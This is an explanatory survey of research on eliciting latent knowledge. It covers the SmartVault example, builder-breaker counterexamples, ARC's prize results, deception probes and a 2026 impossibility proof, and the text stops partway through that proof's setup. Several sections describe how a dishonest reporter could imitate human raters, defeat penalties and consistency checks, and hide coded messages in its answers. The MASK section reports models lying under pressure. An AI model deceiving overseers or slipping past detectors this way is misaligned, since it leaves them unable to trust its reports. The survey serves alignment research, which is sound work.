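# Proposed solutions to eliciting latent knowledge and their partial guarantees for natural-language statements

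## What a model knows and what it says

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it believes, including on questions whose answers its developers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and introduced it with an imaginary building called the SmartVault.

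The SmartVault guards a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the vault's sensors and actuators are too numerous and complicated to run by hand, so an AI system runs them. The core of that system is a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure goes through many action sequences, a second model scores the predicted footage as human raters would, and the vault executes a sequence that scores well. Most of the sequences are too intricate for people to follow, so people judge them by the footage.

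*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling, gives a version of the story in which one sequence lets a thief tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens and leave with the real one. The predictor correctly predicts footage of a diamond on its pedestal, and the raters approve. But it got the footage right by taking the photograph into account, since an unobstructed camera would have shown an empty pedestal. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering, but the raters can't learn of it from the predictor's output.

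Christiano and colleagues agree that more cameras, all watching one another, would help, but they do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around any set of sensors, and people would be constantly competing with their own security system. The researchers would rather ask the predictor whether the footage shows what is really in the room.

"Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate the problem mathematically and point out that an AI system can have latent knowledge without having better sensors than its questioner. In one of their examples, a drone streams raw laser scanner data to an operator. The operator can't interpret the data, but the drone's AI receives the same data and may infer from it the shape and distance of everything nearby.

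### Two reporters that pass the same training

The predictor outputs footage, so to let people question it, Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output on the same network that takes a question in ordinary language and answers it using the predictor's internal computation. The natural way to train a reporter is on cases that people can label. In these cases, a weak AI operates the vault, its plans are simple enough to follow, and any tampering with the camera is clumsy. People write down the right answers, and training adjusts the reporter until it reproduces them. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow.

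To show how the hope can fail, they imagine that the predictor and the human raters each represent the world as a Bayes net, a web of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The two nets have different variables. The raters' net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's might record what is at every point in space.

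One reporter that fits the training data, the direct translator, converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then picks the human description that applies. Another reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the footage, and answers with what a human rater would conclude from them. If asked whether anyone tampered with the camera, the two would answer as follows.

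| What happens in the vault | What a human rater concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief, and nobody touches the camera | No tampering (correct) | "No" | "No" |
| The thief tapes up the photograph crookedly, and its edge shows | Tampering (correct) | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| The photograph fills the frame exactly, and the thief leaves with the diamond | No tampering (wrong) | "Yes" | "No" |

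Only cases that people can label reliably belong in the training data. The two reporters give the same answers in all of these cases and so have the same error, which means the data don't steer gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, toward either one. If raters make mistakes that a network can learn to predict, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes, over the direct translator, which is penalized for correct answers. And if training does produce the human simulator, asking it questions doesn't help, because the search still favours plans that fool the raters and the reporter now gives a reassuring "no" for each such plan.

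Friedl and colleagues call the general case an evaluation simulator, because the grader need not be a person. When ARC announced the 2021 report, it said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The literature uses the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where the concepts in the two models do not correspond.

### When a model knew better

A wrong answer alone does not show that elicitation has failed, because the predictor may also have been wrong. Christiano and colleagues count a case against a training method only if the model answered badly "despite knowing better", and they set three conditions for concluding that it knew better.

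- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer all sorts of hypothetical questions that pin down the meaning of the words.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question concerns something concrete and that the situation is a central example of it, well away from any borderline.
- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

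The taped photograph example meets all of these conditions. A predictor that can also predict human talk about diamonds and rooms has what it needs to interpret "Is the diamond still in the room?" The diamond is in the thief's pocket, so the answer is unambiguous. The predictor got the footage right only because its computation took the photograph into account.

These conditions do not define knowledge, and Christiano and colleagues do not claim that they do. A longer list of informal criteria in their appendix adds a causal test, which says that some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question and that this tracking should be part of the reason the model predicts well. They write that human judgment has to decide the rest until someone solves the problem. This leaves less room for disagreement than it might seem, because every proposal they examined failed on cases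 that nobody would dispute. The lack of a definition would matter much more for a proposal that failed only on disputable cases.

They call this limited demand narrow elicitation. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, where anyone who understood what had happened would agree on the answer. The system does not have to teach people new concepts or volunteer events they have no way to ask about. In one of their examples, someone has hidden tiny machines in the brain of a man named Bob. When Bob is asked for a random number, he replies "7" because the machines nudged a neuron. "It was random" is an acceptable explanation, since people have no better one for such choices in the ordinary case. When Bob is asked for the capital of France, he replies "Paris" because a machine computed the answer and drove his neurons to produce it. Here the explanation "he learned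 it in school" is plainly false, and narrow elicitation has to rule it out.

Christiano and colleagues chose this modest target partly because researchers can agree on whether a method has failed when the questions are plain ones about the world. They are also betting that plain answers are enough. If people can find out whether they are really safe, and whether the world is as it looks, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. By the time it is unclear whether humans are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that narrow elicitation would miss some kinds of manipulation. For example, an expertly chosen ten-second advertisement might, over five years, turn a viewer into someone devoted to making paperclips, without any step that the viewer would recognise as abnormal. They hope to deal with such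 manipulation by other means, such as checking how the same person would have turned out after other advertisements that looked just as harmless.

### Honest and truthful

Whether an answer matches the system's beliefs is separate from whether it is correct. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines three properties by relating what a system states, what it believes and what is true. A system is honest if it believes S whenever it states S, truthful if S is true whenever it states S, and undeluded if S is true whenever it believes S. A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful. An honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods when it reports those beliefs. A system that has no beliefs and states nothing satisfies all three definitions, so they are of interest only for a system that also has to give useful answers.

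The direct translator is honest, but its "no" is false if the predictor has missed the tampering. The human simulator's "no" about the perfectly fitted photograph is both false and dishonest. On easy cases, however, its answers match both the facts and the predictor's beliefs, so the training data cannot reveal its dishonesty. ELK requires honesty rather than truthfulness. Friedl and colleagues explain that truthfulness may be too much to require because no system knows everything about its surroundings, but even a badly informed system can report its best guess. Their formal definition of an honest answer follows that idea.

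Tests on released models show that more accurate models are not necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models on factual propositions, first with a prompt that gave the model a reason to lie and then in neutral wording to establish what it believed. Across 1,500 examples, no model in the published comparison was explicitly honest more than 46% of the time. In a set of 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are out of date, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies.

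The method takes the neutral answer as the belief, which is reasonable for a question like the US poverty rate in 2020. This assumption limits its use for ELK, because a human simulator in the SmartVault would give the same wrong "no" with or without pressure, and the test would score it as honest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states more generally that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

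*Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that the definition is too simple, because a system required to state only what it believes could comply by acquiring convenient beliefs. This objection is strongest for a system that can influence its own beliefs, and weaker for a reporter attached to a predictor that has finished training.

### Statements, activations and scores

A natural-language statement is a sentence that asserts something determinate about the world, so one can treat it as a variable that equals 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not statements, but context can turn them into statements. For example, "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is either true or false. "The camera was not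 tampered with" is a statement once it is clear which camera and what period the speaker means.

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. After the last word of "Cats are mammals", for instance, every layer has a list that depends on the whole sentence, and researchers can record that list regardless of what the model outputs next.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A good probe for truth would return a value near 1 for "Cats are mammals" and near 0 for "Cats are reptiles".

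Fitting a probe normally requires labels, which are unavailable when nobody knows the answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for labels by using contrast pairs. A contrast pair is one question, such as "Are cats mammals?", answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one of the two statements is true, and a researcher can use that fact without knowing which one it is.

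A probe outputs a score, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate two groups. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose a lie detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers at 0.6 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one, and a bad choice can cause many errors even when the AUROC is high.

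### Three kinds of assurance

If the reporter answers "no, the camera was not tampered with", how much a user can conclude depends on what researchers have established about the method used to get the answer.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that yields an honest reporter even in the worst case, however the predictor thinks. They discard a method once anyone describes a coherent case in which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they fear that methods good enough for AI of roughly human ability will fail soon afterwards with little warning. If a method met this standard, the user could conclude from the "no" that the predictor knows of no tampering, even if the predictor were far more capable than any human. The camera might still be compromised, since the predictor could have missed something. Christiano and colleagues had no such method in 2021, and their test for one,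 that determined people can find no counterexample, would not prove that it works in every case.

**Proof under stated assumptions.** Bengio and colleagues study a predictor that assigns probabilities to natural-language statements. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are. Asked about tampering, such a system would express "no" as a low probability. The guarantee applies to a given system only if the assumptions hold for it, which the user would have to check. The theorem bounds the chance of serious harm, but it does not establish that every answer matches every internal belief. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that ELK "is not fully resolved", because a network could hold beliefs that no statement expresses. Under separate assumptions, Friedl and colleagues prove that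 a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee honesty.

Most of the evidence about existing models comes from scores on test cases. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B, but still judged them "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, suggests why a high AUROC may not be enough. Its probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, but caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set for 2% false alarms, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts of Gemini, so it detected signs of falsification in the transcripts rather than what Gemini knew.

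A detector with such a score can more than halve the user's risk of accepting a false denial. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 denials of tampering are false, a detector that catches 56.8% of the false denials and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones will miss about 43 false denials and clear 9,702 true ones. A denial that passes the detector is therefore false about 0.44% of the time, compared with 1% without the detector.

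That figure carries over to the vault only if the vault's cases resemble the test cases, and they may not. Researchers need labels to compute a score, but nobody can label the tampering that matters most. The vault also searches for plans that look good rather than drawing them at random. If a plan is rated higher when the detector finds no tampering, the search will tend to find plans whose tampering the detector misses.

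## Training strategies tested against worst-case counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues used a two-player game to look for a way to train an honest reporter. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which that strategy would produce a dishonest reporter.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how the people who write the labels think.
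3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may object that the case makes no sense, or that training would find the honest reporter after all, and may ask the breaker for more detail.

If the objection succeeds, the breaker needs a new test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find either a strategy that looked sound enough on paper to try in experiments, or a test case in which every strategy they could think of failed, making them doubt that ELK is possible.

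The builder's finished system must also predict about as well and run about as fast as the plain predictor, and training it may take only a little more computation. The worry is that otherwise someone will build the plain predictor instead, even though it can't answer questions. This requirement determines the outcome of several rounds.

### Two Bayes nets

Most of the rounds use the test case from the SmartVault example, in which the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net. Each variable in such a net has a rule that gives the probability of its values once the variables whose arrows point to it (its parents) have theirs. Together the rules fix the probability of every complete state of affairs:

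P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

One uses the net by fixing the observed variables and working out the probabilities of the others' values given those observations, a step called inference. Running a net forward from causes to effects is easy, but inference can be very hard because it means finding the best explanation for the observations.

The predictor takes the first part of the footage and the planned actions as given, infers the other variables in its net, and outputs the later footage. The direct translator computes each variable in the human net as a function of the predictor's variables. The human simulator instead runs inference in the human net from the footage and the actions alone.

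Christiano and colleagues don't expect a neural network to be one big Bayes net. They argue that a predictor could reason like one about some things some of the time, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy predictor and fail on a tidy one. The second argument may not hold, because a method could rely on some regularity of real networks that the tidy case lacks.

### Better labels

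The first strategy, training on easy questions, fails because the human simulator fits the labels as well as the direct translator does. The builder next changes who writes the labels. A trusted person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the footage using their knowledge of the plan. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it.

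The breaker responds with a more thorough simulator, which does the best inference it can in the human net. In effect it checks for all hundred flaws, so it catches number 9. It goes wrong only when the predictor has missed the trick, and then the direct translator goes wrong too, so both again fit the training data equally well. They give different answers later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets a harmless-looking sequence of operations corrupt the computer's memory.

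People could learn about transistors, and AI assistants could help them learn faster. Researchers have proposed several ways to train such assistants safely, including debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which people and AI systems split a hard task into pieces small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than any process of explanation could. They compare training a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, with training a system that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. If the explainer takes far more resources to train, which it might, those resources will run out before people have caught up with the predictor. The bad reporter then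 reasons with the best understanding of the world people could have reached by that point, and misses any tampering that depends on knowledge beyond it. The builder might have won this round if resources were unlimited.

Imitative generalization tries to give people the benefit of gradient descent directly. It searches through possible changes to the human net, using a learned model to estimate how well a person with AI assistants would predict the footage after adopting each change. The search keeps the change with the highest score, which is the estimated quality of the predictions minus a penalty for changes people find improbable. A person then uses the new net to operate the vault and write labels. Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than the assistants, but again assume that it works.

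But the search does not guarantee that the old concepts keep their meaning. The net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or may keep the names but change what they stand for. A person who adopted this net could predict the footage accurately and still not know how to label a question about the diamond.

### Ontology mismatch

The last counterexample is the ontology mismatch that ARC called the core difficulty, and it can take several forms. The AI's concepts may be lower-level than ours. For instance, the AI may think only of atoms and empty space, while people think of solid bodies and fluids. This form is the easiest to picture and supplies many of the examples, but Christiano and colleagues do not think it very likely. They also imagine an AI with higher-level concepts, which makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology without ever representing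 what any individual believes or wants.

They worried most about a mismatch too messy to describe as higher or lower. The AI's rules of thumb for how to think might be tangled up with its beliefs about the world, or it might reason from a web of correlations with no hierarchy. They could recognise some of the internal structure of the large language models of 2021, but could not make sense of most of the rest. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find, but also that the models might become harder to understand as they improved.

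They used "ontology identification" for the part of ELK in which the predictor does inference in some probabilistic model and the difficulty is matching that model to the human one. They could not say whether this was 50% or 5% of what remained. They expected the other large part to be learned optimization, where a network runs its own learning or search process and that process acquires knowledge of its own.

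It may be possible to overcome a mismatch. Suppose that aliens gave us the code of the simulation we live in, together with a renderer that turns it into video. Science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but once people had it, they might need only a few years to find themselves in it, because the right match would be obvious once someone found it. The builder can't train a reporter on obviousness, however, and needs an explicit test that the right match passes and the human simulator fails.

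### Penalties on the reporter

Since labels alone do not separate the two reporters, the builder turns to how each one works and adds a second term to the training loss:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. If the labels contain no errors, both reporters have the same loss on the answers, and training should produce the one with the smaller penalty.

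**Complexity.** A penalty on complexity can favor the human simulator over the direct translator if the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions get longer as the predictor grows, and the model of people stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues give an example in the Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules switch cells on and off. Their predictor tracks every cell, while their imaginary people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1000 by 1000 and think in terms of moving objects. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, so its description grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator needs only the rules by which objects move and collide, which grow more slowly, so it is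 the simpler of the two once the objects are large enough.

**Computation time.** To answer a question, the human simulator must run inference through the human net, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. Here too, a large predictor can reverse the advantage, since in a net with 10¹³ nodes almost any lookup may involve a great many of them. This counterexample is less secure than the one about complexity, because the simulator has to do its best at inference and hard inference takes time. It works only if the training questions are fairly easy for the simulator. Some hard questions, such as one that requires breaking a code, might defeat both reporters and so favor neither. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether someone could assemble questions hard enough to make translation the faster way to answer.

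**Late-computed variables.** The predictor computes its predicted footage last, because it has to work out the theft before it can work out what the theft looks like on camera. The human simulator needs that footage, but the direct translator can answer from earlier variables. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind each variable it reads, as well as for its own computation. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen tears later. The direct translator can answer "the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether the footage will ever show the tear.

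The breaker defeats this with a more careful robber, who first rigs the camera so that it will show a diamond whatever happens. The robber then decides whether to steal the diamond, and will do so only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, it can conclude that people will believe the diamond is in the room, but not yet whether it will be. An honest reporter must use more computation to keep reading until the predictor has worked out what the robber does next. A faster reporter stops as soon as it finds an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or people will think so. It then answers "the diamond is safe", even if the robber goes on to steal it. People's beliefs are correct in the training data, so this shortcut never produces an error there, and the penalty favors it if it ever saves computation on that data.

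**Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors.** The builder penalizes a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. This is meant to favor the direct translator, which depends on what the variables in one particular predictor stand for. It might detect a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and its answers would become meaningless if those variables came to stand for something else. The human simulator needs only the variables that hold the footage, so it works with a great many predictors. Nobody can count the predictors a reporter works with, so the algorithm estimates the number by how easily gradient descent finds another predictor that fits the reporter.

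A bad reporter can get around this by memorizing what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, it spot-checks a random part of the predictor. If the check fails, it gives nonsense, and otherwise it simulates a human, so it works with only that predictor. Memorizing the predictor is easy if it is simple to describe. Even an enormous predictor can be simple to describe; a physics simulation, for instance, applies the same few laws to every atom.

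### Checking answers against one another

The human simulator handles each input separately, giving whatever answer would convince a person who saw that footage. Comparing its answers across inputs might therefore expose it. In the simplest case, two runs have nearly the same actions and footage, but the tampering leaves a visible trace in only one. If a reporter's answers describe tampering in that run and deny it in the other, they are probably based on what people can see.

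Christiano and colleagues also consider a subtler sign. Suppose that on some set of inputs the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with its own camera so that all seems well. The diamond then looks safe about 2% of the time. Let X be a feature of the vault's actions that looks harmless but helps corrupt the camera, such as repeated access to one memory location. The predictor has learned this and assigns a 49% chance to tampering when X is present. People can notice X but don't recognize its significance, so they still put the chance at 1%.

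When X is present, the predicted footage shows a safe diamond about 50% of the time. A person who sees such footage thinks there is about a 50% chance that a real defense explains it and about a 50% chance that a tampered camera does, so each gets a 25% probability overall in the simulator's answers. The person rarely believes that both happened, because either one is enough to explain the footage.

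| Chance, given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera was tampered with | 49% | 25% |
| The diamond is really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |
| Both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | under 1% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond rarely occur together, though nothing in the vault prevents both. This pattern comes from how people reason backwards from footage. In a real vault, tampering and keeping the diamond safe might compete for the same equipment, so the translator's answers could also show some negative correlation. The simulator's correlation would still be more negative whenever X makes the diamond look safe more often than people expect. If X makes it look safe less often than they expect, the simulator's correlation would be less negative than the translator's.

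An algorithm in the report's appendix turns such checks into a penalty.

1. Choose a quantity that people can put into words, with a complete list of its possible values. For the vault, this is whether each of four statements is true: X is present, someone tampered with the camera, the diamond is safe, and the diamond looks safe. They have 16 combinations.
2. Draw many inputs, run the predictor on each, and ask the reporter which value fits.
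3. Count the answers to get a probability for each value.
4. Have a person rate how implausible it is that a good predictor with an honest reporter would give those probabilities. The rating is the penalty.

The rater can use the 16 probabilities to tell whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe given X, and therefore which direction of correlation to penalize. This check is far more demanding for a reporter than a contrast pair, which requires only that "yes" and "no" not both be right.

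The builder hopes that a bad reporter would need a lot of computation to fake consistency. If the training process picks inputs at random, the reporter can't predict which of its other answers the rater will compare with the present one, and there are too many possibilities to check. Christiano and colleagues draw a parallel with complexity theory, where a weak judge who questions two witnesses separately can verify much harder claims than a judge who questions one, because the two witnesses must give consistent answers without conferring. Honesty might then be the least computationally demanding way to stay consistent.

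The breaker responds with a reporter designed to pass the check. It starts from the human simulator's beliefs and searches for combinations like the one above, in which imitating people would produce a correlation that reveals the imitation. It then adjusts its answers in the opposite direction, leaves the predicted footage unchanged, and repeats this until the gain in consistency outweighs the loss from departing from human judgments.

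Most of this work depends only on the size of the human model, so it takes little computation compared with running a huge predictor. The exception is learning in which direction people are wrong about the footage given X, because the obvious way for the reporter to learn this is to run the predictor several times. The breaker therefore supposes that an intermediate model exists. If the human net has size N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, a model of size 2N might reveal most of the human errors with very little computation.

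Christiano and colleagues argue that if consistency checks could identify the truth unaided, people would not need a preference for simple theories to choose between coherent stories, and they plainly do. They call this general argument against the checks "very far from watertight". The breaker's case also assumes an intermediate model, and this assumption is perhaps its weakest point. If people's errors came to light only in the full predictor, faking consistency could be harder than answering honestly. The penalty has a weakness too, because people's beliefs contain real mistakes, and a reporter that manufactures the right correlations can look more consistent to them than an honest one.

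### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals and received 197, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample listed so far. ARC then published new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

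Several entrants proposed training that favors reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. If two worlds produce identical footage, but the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other, the human simulator must give the same answers in both, while the direct translator will not. However, footage always leaves people with a range of worlds they think possible. A bad reporter can pick one of these at random and answer as if it were real, using the predictor's internal state as its random seed (the number that determines a computer's "random" choices). Its answers then change whenever the state changes, but they still give the questioner no information about the diamond.

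Another group proposed training a series of reporters alongside increasingly strong predictors, and penalizing only the change from each reporter to the next. With a weak enough predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer, and small updates might then preserve it. Machine learning researchers commonly have a similar hope that a system trained early to be honest will stay honest. ARC replies that a predictor may at some point start using a second way of modelling the world alongside the first. The reporter must then learn to translate the new part, and if human simulation is simpler than learning that translation, training will add simulation for the new part and keep translation for the old.

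The most common winning idea was to make other software depend on the reporter's answers. In one version, a second network has to predict the rest of the video, or the predictor's activations, by querying the reporter in ordinary language. A reporter that gives only the answers people would reach themselves leaves out much of the predictor's latent knowledge, so the second network should do better with a direct translator.

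The reporter would do better still with a code, passing information through its choice of words or its answers to questions on which people have no opinion. Entrants tried to close these channels by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with each other. The Alignment Research Center considered this real progress, because a hidden code is much harder to compute if the answers must also form a coherent story. But it found that the reporter could still encode messages in claims that nothing else in the story constrains, such as claims about the far side of the moon. A designer can leave out questions about the moon, but wherever people think tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle whether it happened, so the reporter can also encode information in its answer about tampering.

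A related proposal makes the predictor do part of its reasoning in human terms. The predictor runs for a while, and the reporter translates its state into the human model. Another AI reasons further within that model, and the result goes back to the predictor. This added reasoning improves the predictions if the reporter translates faithfully, but it is redundant if the reporter merely simulates a person, since the reporter would already have done the human reasoning itself.

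However, a reporter's description can be useful without being true. Suppose the predictor needs the answer to a long calculation. The reporter can describe a fictional room with a computer that is running this calculation and whose output decides what happens next. The AI that reasons in the human model then does the calculation and returns the result, but its "beliefs" along the way have nothing to do with the vault. The translation could also be partly true. A reporter could describe what a dozen extra cameras would show if someone installed them, which helps with prediction but fails whenever the robber's trick would fool those cameras too. To rule out such cases, a designer would have to show that faithful translation is the best use of the interface.

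### How much a counterexample shows

Even an unlikely counterexample counts against a strategy, so the number of counterexamples does not measure how often these strategies would fail in practice. Most of the counterexamples also rest on the premise that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating from the predictor. If real predictors use concepts close to human ones, translation may be simple or fast to compute, and a modest penalty, or even training on easy questions, may be enough. Christiano and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They also suggest that a method that fails on a tidy Bayes net of 10⁹ parameters might work on real networks of up to 10¹² parameters, where only some of the parameters belong to a single model of the world.

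If they faced a powerful AI and had little time, Christiano and colleagues would still use the defeated strategies. They would train many reporters on different data with different penalties, and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails will most likely repeat what people already believe, so even a single report of tampering deserves attention, provided that training never rewarded any reporter for reporting tampering or merely for differing from the others. With this approach, only one of the reporters has to be good. It does not help if every penalty favors simulating human beliefs over answering honestly, since all the reporters would then make the same mistake. Christiano and colleagues expected even this combination to fail for large models with learned optimization.

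### What ARC left open and did next

Three lines of work had no clear counterexample in 2021. In the first, a penalty may never make honesty exactly the best policy, but a good enough penalty may still produce a reporter that contains a direct translator along with some misleading shortcuts. People could then use imitative generalization to learn the parts separately and keep only the translator.

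In the second, the reporter contains only a few facts that pick out each concept, for instance that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly. A search then finds whatever in the predictor fits those facts. This description could be shorter than one of everything people know about diamonds. But the facts must somehow exclude the human simulator, or the search will find the simulator instead.

The third line of research, which excited the researchers most, involves examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers meet this expectation because something in the predictor links the two facts, whereas the human simulator's answers do so because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If researchers could define these reasons mathematically, they could train a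 reporter to be consistent for the right reason.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) pursued this third line in late 2022 with *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which proposed to explain why the diamond normally appears on camera and to flag any case the explanation does not cover. Paul Christiano (2022) worked through a small example in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. Two sensors lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were unrelated, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but in the example this happens on 0.01%. The cause is a glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Researchers who don't know this can still look for an explanation of the excess based on the workings of their predictive model. In a new case, they check whether the steps in that explanation took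 place, and if they did, the signal came from a glider.

The 2021 report had hinted that the simplest argument would pick out the right cause, but Christiano later wrote that this does not always work. Christiano's replacement test flags a case if any good explanation of the training data fails to cover it. The test may also reject a real glider that formed in an unusual way, because the explanation covers how gliders normally form as well as how they travel. Christiano acknowledged that detecting anything unusual might be useful but would not solve ELK.

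ARC's work has since moved further from questions and answers. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ELK as making sense philosophically but being hard to turn into experiments on current models. According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC reoriented in 2025 around the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of its researchers, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights, more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC hopes eventually to use this approach to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, without having to observe it doing so. The researcher lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner", and writes that nobody has yet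 turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

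## The proof that rewarding correct answers cannot ensure honesty

Each counterexample in the builder and breaker's game defeats one strategy, and most of them rely on the assumption that simulating people is simpler or faster than translating from the predictor. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues published a proof that covers a class of strategies and does not need this assumption. They show that if training rewards an agent for its answers and does not favor one agent over another that earns the same reward, it may produce an evaluation simulator even if every reward it gave was correct.

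### A weather reporter drawn as a diagram

The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets whose arrows run from cause to effect, with two extra kinds of node. The value of a decision node is set by a rule that an agent chooses, and a utility node holds the score that training tries to maximize. The other nodes, called chance variables, describe the world. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent sees that variable before it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which variables an objective gives a system reason to respond to, such as whether a model that predicts students' grades has a reason to let race affect its predictions.

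The main example in the proof is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with three measurements (temperature, rainfall and wind speed) and a question. Nobody has measured the sunshine, but sunshine influences the measurements. The diagram has these arrows:

- from the sunshine Y to the measurements M₁, M₂ and M₃
- from the measurements and the question Q to the answer D
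- from the measurements, the question and the answer to the utility U

The utility is 1 if the question asks for a measurement and the answer gives its value, and 0 otherwise. No arrow runs from Y to U because the developers have no record of the sunshine to check answers against.

A diagram can also represent a change in conditions. Suppose the temperatures in the reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5, and the developers switch to reports from hotter countries, where temperatures average 20°C with a standard deviation of 4. This replaces the rule for one variable, temperature, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Friedl and colleagues represent every difference between training and later use as a replacement of this kind, which they call a distributional shift.

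A variable is observable for an agent if an arrow runs from it into that agent's decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Neptune was latent for all astronomers until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, even though astronomers had already inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The sunshine is latent for both the weather AI and its developers. The proof relies on the fact that the developers' objective can depend only on variables they observe.

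### Capable agents and training strategies

A policy is a rule for choosing an answer given a report and a question. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that assigns a policy to every distributional shift, so the definition covers the system's behavior even under conditions it has never encountered. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected utility under every shift.

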